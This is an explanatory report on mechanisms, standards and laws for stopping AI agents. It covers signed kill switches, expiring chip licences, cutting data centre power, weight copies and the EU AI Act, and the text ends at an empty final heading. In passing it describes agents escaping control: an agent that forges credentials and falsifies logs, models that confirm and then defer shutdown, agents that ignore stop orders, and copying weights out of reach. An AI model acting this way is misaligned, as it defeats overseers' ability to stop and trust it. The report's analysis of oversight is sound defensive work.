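Anyone inside a factory can press its emergency stop, but outsiders can't reach it. A stop command sent over the internet lacks this protection, so the mechanism has to check who sent it. Usually, the operator signs the command digitally with a secret key, and the mechanism verifies the signature with the matching public key. The command should also include the time and a number that the operator uses only once, or an intruder could record a genuine stop command and send it again later. The secret key should be kept on a separate physical device, away from any server the agent can reach.

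A stolen key would still let an intruder stop the system. A company can reduce this risk with a two-person rule, but each extra approval slows the stop. Suppose five employees hold keys, each has a 70% chance of responding within five minutes, and an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing any given key.

| Approvals needed | Chance of a stop within five minutes | Chance that an intruder can trigger one |
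|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 83.7% | 0.001% |
| All five | 16.8% | Practically zero |

Requiring two approvals cuts the intruder's chance by a factor of 50 and slows the switch only slightly. Requiring all five would make the switch almost useless. These figures depend on the five employees being independent, but an intruder might steal several keys with one convincing fake email, and all five employees might be on the same flight.

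The rule can also depend on how much the stop would disrupt. One person could be allowed to pause a single agent, since a mistaken pause does little harm if the job has a good safe state. Withdrawing a model from every customer or restarting anything that someone has stopped could require two approvals.

Regular drills matter because a broken stop mechanism looks the same as a working one until somebody uses it. If hidden faults occur at random, on average λ times a year, and staff test the mechanism every T years and repair what they find, it is broken roughly λT/2 of the time. With an average of one fault every five years, the mechanism is broken about 10% of the time if staff test it annually and about 0.8% if they test it monthly. A drill that ended a real run might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before the September incident.

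Drills also reveal expired keys and old phone numbers, and they make people decide in advance what justifies a stop, which is hard to decide under pressure. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, because shutting down a system hurts a company's competitiveness and disrupts its operations.

### Chips that stop when a licence runs out

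All these mechanisms need a command to arrive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed a mechanism that, like a heartbeat signal, needs no stop command. A security module on each AI chip would keep the chip working only while it held a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

In a typical design, renewal would work as follows:

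1. The module sends its serial number and a new random number to the licence issuer.
2. If the issuer still authorises the chip, it signs a reply containing both numbers and a period of validity.
3. The module checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The chip runs until the period ends, then stops unless the module has obtained another licence.

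A thief can block an ordinary stop order by unplugging the network cable. A licensed chip therefore has to stop when its licence is not renewed, so that unplugging the cable stops the chip once the licence runs out. The module needs its own clock, because an agent that controlled the computer could otherwise keep the chip running by setting the time back.

The length of the licence determines both how quickly the issuer can stop a chip and how easily the chip stops by mistake. If a licence lasts L hours and the chip renews it every R hours, the chip can run for up to L hours after the issuer decides to stop it, and it can keep running through any loss of contact shorter than L − R hours. With a 24-hour licence and hourly renewal, a stop could take a day, but the issuer could be offline for 23 hours without disrupting anyone. Berkeley's Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could require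 a message every minute. That would be fast enough for many emergencies, but a fault of a minute or so at the issuer could stop every chip that depended on it.

Suppose 100,000 chips, each earning $3 an hour, stop for four hours because the issuer's server has failed. The owner loses $1.2 million in revenue, plus any work the software hadn't saved. The harm to customers could be much greater if a hospital was using some of the chips. An attacker could also cause the same kind of stop by flooding the issuer with traffic. Issuers could reduce the danger by running several independent servers and staggering the expiry dates. The module could also give software a few minutes to save its work before the chip stops.

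CNAS wrote in 2024 that companies already used hardware operating licences in some commercial settings. Axios reports that, according to CNAS, current versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. A licence that protects a manufacturer's revenue doesn't have to withstand attacks by a government or by an AI agent with expert hacking skills. CNAS also said, according to Axios, that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip.

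*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, opposes plans of this kind from CNAS and RAND. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that hackers would target the switch and that governments could use it to shut down projects they dislike. A later CNAS report favours more research on such hardware but recalls the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door for officials and serious security flaws.

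A licence is also indiscriminate, because it stops whatever the chip is doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists more selective controls alongside chip kill switches, including limits on the connections between chips, and external measurements that help classify what a computer is running.

### The building and its network

A data centre's staff can switch off a server or a row of servers by hand. Many data centres also have an emergency button, meant for fires, that cuts all power to a room, including the backup supply. This is the closest thing to a plug that most AI systems have. It works without the agent's cooperation or a special chip, but somebody has to know which building the system is running in. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, points out that the operator may also be unwilling,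 unreachable or compromised.

Disconnecting the network can protect people elsewhere while leaving the machines intact for investigators. If the building's operator refuses to do this, the authorities would have to get every company that provides a connection to cut it, and Colgan and colleagues note that missing even one path is a problem. They consider the legal powers for compelling these companies ill-suited to the task, untested or both.

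A disconnected agent also keeps running. If the records agent and both databases are in the same building, cutting the internet connection won't stop the agent from deleting records, and may block the employee's remote stop command. Staff should cut the connection first only if the danger is outside the building.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues ask whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They put this last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and leave aside a threat to civilisation, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles.

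In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on computers in a shared data centre. The model's developer controls neither the agent nor its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of its access, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it falsified logs.

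The firm's monitoring has therefore failed, revoking known credentials isn't enough, and the developer can't shut the agent down. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause such failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly. They identify five ways such an order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

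The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them on data centres to relieve the grid while the computers keep running. In May 2026 the Secretary of Energy authorised PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern US, to direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during severe shortages, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*. By July the department had issued six such authorisations for PJM, Spotlight PA (2026) reports.

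Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Grid records from 10 July 2024 show how this happens. A fault on a power line caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, batteries take over instantly when the voltage drops and can supply the computers until generators start. Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three drops within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and most of it didn't return for hours.

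PJM recorded another event of about that size in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand moved to backup power without warning. In the terms used for cars, a data centre is fail-operational when its power fails, so cutting its power from outside triggers a fault it was designed to handle. Nobody was trying to shut these data centres down, and their own staff could have switched off the computers at any time, so the events show only that cutting grid power isn't enough.

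In the July event, operators brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, so a sudden disconnection of one large data centre probably wouldn't cause a blackout. However, some data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 projects, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, that would use on-site power as their main supply.

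If private firms won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic way to force a shutdown, and cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. A court can order the data centre's operator to switch off the servers, which backup generators could keep running after a grid cut. It can also limit the order to the agent's servers so that other tenants aren't affected. But a court order takes time, and Heatmap notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before the order takes effect. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

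### Copies and open weights

How fast an agent can move depends on what it has to copy. The software that runs an agent in a loop is often small enough to copy in seconds, but it still has to call a model. If it calls a company's model over the internet, the company can stop every copy, wherever it is running, by refusing its requests. This is the strongest argument for a stop at the model service. Such a stop fails if the software can switch to a model whose weights are public.

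A copy of the weights doesn't depend on the developer, but it is much larger. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them out of a data centre takes about 2 hours 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, or more than nine days if the rate is capped at 10 megabits per second. A response that takes an hour would be fast enough to stop either transfer if monitoring catches it early. Once the copy is complete, the developer has no direct way to switch it off. Someone has to find the hardware and persuade or compel its owner to shut it down. If the owner is the thief, the remaining options are to cut off network access, go to court or perhaps let a chip licence expire.

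Models with published weights are even harder to stop, because thousands of people may legally hold copies. A hosting company can stop a particular copy that is causing harm, but no level offers a way to stop every copy. Chip licences would come closest, but they would have to cover every chip that could run the model. A small model can run on a home computer, which mandatory licences for data centre chips would not cover.

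A stop at the receiving end still works against such a copy. A bank can refuse an agent's transfers and a hospital can revoke a password the agent stole, even if nobody knows where the agent is running. This limits the harm but doesn't end the agent, and each target has to defend itself. Vermeer has also explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Hall calls this idea far more speculative, and such agents would themselves need a reliable stop mechanism.

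### Rented machines and essential services

A model can also run on rented machines in several countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems. A court in either country might control only the customer or only the chips. If one cloud company rents out all the machines, suspending the customer's account is the best option, because it can take effect in every country at once.

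When an agent runs at several companies, a single uncooperative company can leave the stop incomplete. If an agent runs in five countries and each country has an independent 90% chance of shutting down its part within a day, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. A partial stop might be worse than a short delay if it gave the agent time to make more copies, so the authorities would also have to coordinate their timing.

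Stopping a service that critical infrastructure depends on could hurt people, even if the operator knows exactly where it runs and can stop it in seconds. The US Defense Department has called an xAI data centre critical to national security, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). Officials who regard a data centre that way will be slow to switch it off, even if its model is misbehaving.

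Stopping the whole service is reasonable only if its users have a tested fallback. Otherwise, it is usually best to disable only the agent's tools. A power company could block an assistant from changing settings while still letting engineers ask it questions and check the answers themselves. If the answers are also unreliable, the company has to do without the assistant.

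## Technical standards for stopping and failing safely

A power company that buys an AI assistant can't easily see whether the supplier has ever tested the stop mechanism. Technical standards can help. These published documents set out how to build, test or manage something, so a buyer can ask for one by number and an auditor can check a product against it. EN 60204-1, for example, defines three stop categories for machines. In most standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a product that ignores a recommendation still conforms.

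Committees of experts from companies, universities and public bodies write these standards. Some committees work through IEEE, an association of engineers, and others through ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Europe has its own standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC.

Standards are voluntary unless a law requires them, a customer writes them into a contract, or a public body makes them a condition for bidding. The EU often uses a milder method, the harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests to support a particular law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities presume that a product meeting such a standard meets the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A company may still prove compliance another way.

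Suppose an auditor examines the records job, in which the agent received a stop order, finished its batch before stopping, and left the firewall open. Most people would call that a failure, but the auditor has to identify a requirement that the agent didn't meet.

### IEEE 7009 and the missing scale

Judging by title, the most relevant standard is IEEE 7009-2024, on fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to IEEE (2024), it provides a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024. It is free to read.

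The IEEE P7009 working group wanted its standard to apply across industries. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), a progress report by members of the group, outlines two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. These were examples used in drafting, so they don't show that any company has applied the finished standard.

The project's original scope also included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. IEEE's summary of the published standard repeats the rest of that scope almost word for word but omits the scale, which suggests that the group dropped it or made it less prominent. An auditor could have used a scale to fail any agent below a set score. But it would have been hard to write, since a drone that lands gently and a database agent that restores a firewall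 have little in common to measure.

The group published a list of the 505 sources it had collected, including 365 syntheses of earlier research, 70 individual studies and 44 other standards. Wallace, who chairs the group, introduces the list in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* and warns that a source on it didn't necessarily influence the standard. Each entry gives a title, a year and a link, but not the requirement that the source supports. The list is therefore a good reading list on failure and safety, but a developer can't use it to find out why a particular requirement is there or whether following it reduces harm.

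An extension, P7009.1, may suit AI agents better. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes it as defining capabilities for intervening when a system behaves anomalously in operation. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and a working group is still developing it. The scrambled addresses would count as anomalous behaviour even though no component was broken, but a person or a monitoring system would still have to notice them.

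Wallace describes IEEE 7009 as a requirements-based framework, so an auditor could probably fail a developer who had designed no safe state for the records job. This assumes the developer had agreed to follow the standard.

### Taking control back under ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, covers how someone outside an AI system can intervene in it. The first edition came out in April 2024, and ISO/IEC still listed it as the published edition in July 2026.

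Under TS 8200, a controllable AI system consists of two systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes it controllable. The standard treats the second as external to the first, which fits the advice to keep a stop mechanism out of the agent's reach, although a system that is external in this sense could still run on the same machine.

Under the specification, a controllable system must be able to show its state to a controller, who is an authorised person or another external agent, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The records agent had trouble with both because its reports did not show that addresses were going to the wrong customers.

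A controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, the new controller takes over a set of control points (engagement), and the old one releases them (disengagement). Engagement can include a confirmation that the transfer has happened. Taking control doesn't by itself change what the system is doing, because the new controller still has to give an instruction.

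A transfer of control can easily be left half complete. Suppose the employee takes over the gateway that carries the agent's tool calls, but a sub-agent with a direct connection keeps the firewall password. The employee has engaged control of the gateway, but the sub-agent hasn't released control of the firewall, so each could undo the other's changes to it. Under TS 8200, designers should remove or reduce uncertainty during a transfer and consider the cost of control, which includes time, energy and side effects. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits and barely interrupts either side, but a transfer time that is reasonable for a database may be far too long for a car.

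TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. This is stricter than Stolte and colleagues' definition, which allows some risk. Any other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. If the company can't tell whether batch 41 finished, the system is in an unsafe state until somebody finds out, even if every record turns out to be fine.

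The term "out of control state" suits machines that stop whenever they can, so it fits language models less well. It means an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions", for example because a connection has failed. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover an agent that can stop but carries on, as Kimi K3 did when it confirmed a shutdown order and deferred it. An auditor could argue that an agent that reliably ignores an order is unable to follow it, but the developer could reasonably dispute this.

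TS 8200 includes requirements, levels of controllability and functional tests that an auditor can use, but its introduction describes it as primarily guidance for design and use. A newer ISO/IEC document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment as a draft until February 2026, and its title suggests that it will also advise more than it requires.

### What functional safety can measure

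The functional safety standards set the strictest tests of those discussed here. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems and other protective measures working correctly. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates equipment that might do harm from the safety systems meant to prevent that harm. In the records job, the agent would be the equipment and the gateway that can block it would be the safety system.

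IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, each level limits the average chance that it fails when needed. If a function passes all *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its chance of failing is below *p* once (1 − *p*)ⁿ is less than 0.05. This takes about 3/*p* tests.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests without a failure for 95% confidence |
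|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The best current models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, failed to stop in no more than 0.3% of Biyani and colleagues' main tests. That rate is within the range for level 2, but it wouldn't qualify either model for that level, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the tests resemble the situations in which someone will need the stop. A model's failures are likely to cluster, so an order that fails once may fail nearly every time in a similar job. The results may also no longer apply after the developer updates the model.

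IEC 61508 also covers how software is developed. Developers are expected to trace each safety requirement through the design to the code and then to a test. Nobody can do that for a language model, because no particular set of weights implements "stop when ordered". The 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

That edition is under revision. Consultation on a draft third edition of the general requirements had finished by May 2025, and publication was planned for September 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). CENELEC opened a ballot on the draft software requirements in February 2025.

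ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses the gap for learned components. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, and engineers can bring the second up to standard with additional methods. No known set of methods is enough for the third, which would probably include a large language model that made safety decisions by itself. The report also considers how a system uses AI, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on safety because engineers have kept it separate from the safety functions. For the records job, this favours leaving the stop to a simple gateway. As a technical report, it contains no requirements that an agent could fail to meet.

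ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies this kind of thinking to AI in road vehicles and builds on the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers the model, its training data and monitoring after release. Including the training data is sensible for a learned pedestrian detector, whose faults may come from the images used to train it. The standard doesn't apply to an agent that edits databases.

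### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act needs standards that cover AI systems in many industries, and they are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules on these systems. The earliest of those rules now apply from December 2027.

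In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies could skip the final vote, but they would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. The published standard could therefore contain an ambiguous clause on stopping, for example, even if someone had pointed out the problem.

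The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal listed it. An auditor could use it to fail a developer whose procedures for managing software changes are poor. But it applies to the organisation, and a well-run organisation can still release an agent that delays acting on stop orders.

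The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is more relevant. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on how quickly a person has to react and on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also includes functional requirements for letting a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. A clause on safe states could give the auditor a requirement to cite about the open firewall.

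The AI Act mentions fail-safe plans under robustness, and the standard for robustness is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from Serbia's standards body ISS, shows that the committee originally combined accuracy and robustness in part 2 of EN 18229. Robustness is now a separate part 5. DIN gives its start date as 4 August 2026, so it is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

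Speeding up the work has also raised concerns about openness. The joint committee had about 200 direct members, all experts, from about 25 countries, according to Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired it (Hallensleben, 2025). On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime, companies can use national guidance, such as the guide to human oversight from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025).

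Even a finished oversight standard would leave out many agents. The Commission requested these standards for high-risk systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure, hiring or law enforcement. The power company's assistant might count as high-risk, but the records agent probably wouldn't. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, which most agents run on.

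### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the most direct description of a stoppable agent. It comes from researchers, companies and government institutes rather than a standards body. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with.

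They divide the work among developers, deployers and whoever controls the environment the agent runs in. Developers should build a stop outside the agent's reasoning, let operators redirect the agent without ending the whole job, and provide a graduated response, from slowing the agent down and pausing it to isolating it and shutting it off. Deployers decide how serious a problem must be to trigger each step. Whoever controls the environment is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

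That last duty would settle a likely argument after the records job. The software firm could say that its agent eventually stopped, and the IT department could say that it never told the agent to leave the firewall open. If the IT department runs the servers, it is responsible for reversing the change. If a cloud provider runs them, the department and the provider may share that responsibility, and it would help to agree on this beforehand.

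The report's examples show that companies have already built parts of this. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that begins with rate limits on tool calls and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions into chunks that software can undo together. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running the kill switch for OpenClaw on a separate control system that the agent can't alter. OpenClaw is the agent that ignored messages from Summer Yue, one of the report's contributors.

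Bengio and colleagues acknowledge some large gaps. Their controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and don't address an agent that works as engineered but pursues the wrong goals. They also don't cover how to retire an agent, including revoking its credentials and ending its background tasks, even though a forgotten agent can still have a password.

### Could an auditor fail the agent?

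An auditor can fail the records agent only if a standard covers it, the agent has broken one of the standard's requirements, and the auditor can measure the breach. The company must also have a reason to accept the result.

| Text | Status | Use against the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009 | Published 2024 | Probably, if the developer planned no safe state |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published 2024 | Yes if the agent can't take instructions, doubtful if it only delays |
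| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition, under revision | Could fail the gateway, but has no workable test for the model |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | No, because it has no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | No, because it covers only road vehicles |
| EN 18286 | Published 2026 | Could fail the developer's procedures if the system is high-risk |
| EN 18229-3 | Draft | Perhaps once final, if the system is high-risk |
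| Singapore Consensus | Published 2026 | No, because it is guidance |

An auditor could fail the agent more easily for the open firewall than for the delay, because several of these texts deal with safe states and anyone can check a firewall. To judge the delay, the auditor needs to know how quickly the agent should have stopped, and a general standard can't give one figure for both a database job and a robot arm. It could, however, require each developer to state a figure, as Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue does, and then test against it.

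A customer can turn guidance into requirements by contract, without waiting for the standards bodies. The contract for the records job could require the gateway to block all the job's tool calls within two seconds of a signed stop order, and a separate program to close the firewall and settle the current batch within one minute. It could also require that the agent have no means of changing either program. The supplier would have to demonstrate this in 299 consecutive runs on a copy of the databases, with the order arriving at a random point in each, and the system would fail the test if any run failed.

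The system could pass those runs even if the agent ignored every stop order, because the gateway does the stopping. If the company also wants to redirect the agent partway through a job, the contract needs a separate test of whether the model follows the new instructions.

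## Laws in force that require or allow a stop

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so many customers will depend on what the law requires of every supplier. A law can require a company to build a stop into a system, require a company to use the stop when something goes wrong, or let a public authority order a stop. In the records job, the software firm might have to supply a gateway that can block the agent, the IT department might have to use that gateway once it has reason to think customers are at risk, or a regulator might be able to order either of them to halt the job.

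These rules depend on one another because an official's order achieves little without a mechanism to carry it out, and people may ignore a mechanism if nobody is required to use it. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

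Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement of any kind in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law about labelling.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put them on the market. They must build each system so that the people overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state.

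The most useful part of this rule is the requirement that the system stop in a safe state. If stopping at once would leave a system dangerous, a button that only cuts the power doesn't meet the requirement. But the Act doesn't define a safe state, and the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers can dispute how much it requires. They must still assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use, so a customer can at least check what the stop is supposed to do.

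Article 14 doesn't mention systems that resist being stopped. The closest text is the statement in recital 73 that a system should have built-in constraints it can't override. The recital is explanatory and has no binding force of its own.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe plan is one option among several. The article also requires protection against attackers, but it has no specific rule about keeping a system secure while it stops.

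The Act can also require companies to use a stop. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Perez objects that these companies judge for themselves whether they have such a reason. The deployer depends on instructions that the provider wrote, and may have no independent way to discover the risk.

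National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can order a stop. If a system presents a risk and breaches the EU AI Act, they can give its operator up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and then act themselves. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. But no authority can use the Article 14 stop button or order anyone to press it, and an agent that can delete hundreds of files a second could do a lot of damage in 15 working days.

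### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them with less than a week to spare. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two new dates:

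- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

The delay covers Articles 14 and 15 and the duties to suspend, withdraw or recall a system, but not the authorities' enforcement powers, which have applied since August 2026. Until December 2027, an authority can therefore order a company to withdraw a system, but it can enforce few of the Act's duties on stopping systems.

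Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after the deadline without adding a stop button, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For software that changes every few weeks, the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Factory robots and other machinery now come under the EU's machinery regulation instead. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

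The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. An AI company's own agent would usually fall under the AI Office, while an agent that a software firm built on the same model would fall under a national authority. The AI Office can withdraw or recall a system, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't comply. But if a national authority asks it to act, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

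### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

The stop-button rule covers a general-purpose model only if the model is part of a high-risk system. Under Article 93, however, the Commission can ask a company to limit access to any general-purpose model it provides, take the model off the market or recall it. If the company refuses, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's power under Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it.

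Withdrawing a model stops all customer work that relies on it, but Article 93 doesn't require the provider to prepare in advance a way to withdraw the model without harming the people who depend on it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet the EU AI Act's obligations for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Those obligations have applied since August 2025. Under Measure 4.2 of the code's safety chapter, which covers these models, a signatory that doesn't find a model's systemic risks acceptable must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

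The Code lists the risk that people lose the ability to shut a model down. A signatory that found its model reliably resisting shutdown would therefore have to assess that risk and act if it were unacceptable. But the signatory makes this assessment itself, and it has a great deal of money at stake in the result.

### Asian laws: emergencies and illegal content

Article 60 of South Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The request doesn't depend on the company's own view of the risk, which is unusual among the laws Perez surveyed.

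The weakness is that companies do not have to build a shutdown mechanism, although the science minister can list emergency shutdown among the recommended safety measures. A company without a mechanism might well argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated organisation supports it.

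South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require companies to have a way to stop an AI system. Companies must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. Both duties would be difficult to meet without a way to stop the system. The act mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. The minister can order a company to end a violation of the act, but only after an investigation.

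China's rules require AI providers to use a stop in some cases and allow regulators to order one, mostly to control information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. These rules were not designed to cover errors such as an agent assigning addresses to the wrong customers.

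Measures on human-like interactive services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in the survey that even partly covers what a company must preserve when it stops a system. Investigators can't work out why an agent went wrong if the shutdown erases its history.

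Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. The law doesn't require a stop button, but a company that must suspend its system promptly has a strong reason to build one.

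### American states require reports

No American law specifically about AI lets an authority halt a running system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the authority should do with the report.

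SB 53 could enforce a stop indirectly. It penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so a developer whose framework promised to halt a running model under certain conditions would have to do so. However, Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that they provide for delaying development or withholding a release, not for stopping a model already in use, so there is probably no such promise to enforce at present.

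Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same approach and adds annual independent audits from 2028. It also appears to impose no duty to build or use a stop. The audits could make a developer's promises more credible, but auditors checking a company against its own framework would test a stop only if the framework included one.

California's AI Transparency Act, the seventh binding law in Perez's survey, imposes a narrow duty to stop. Providers of generative AI must include a disclosure in their content that identifies where it came from. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can't include the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This duty concerns only the disclosure, and no state law requires anyone to be able to stop an agent that is, for example, deleting customer records.

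### The June 2026 withdrawal

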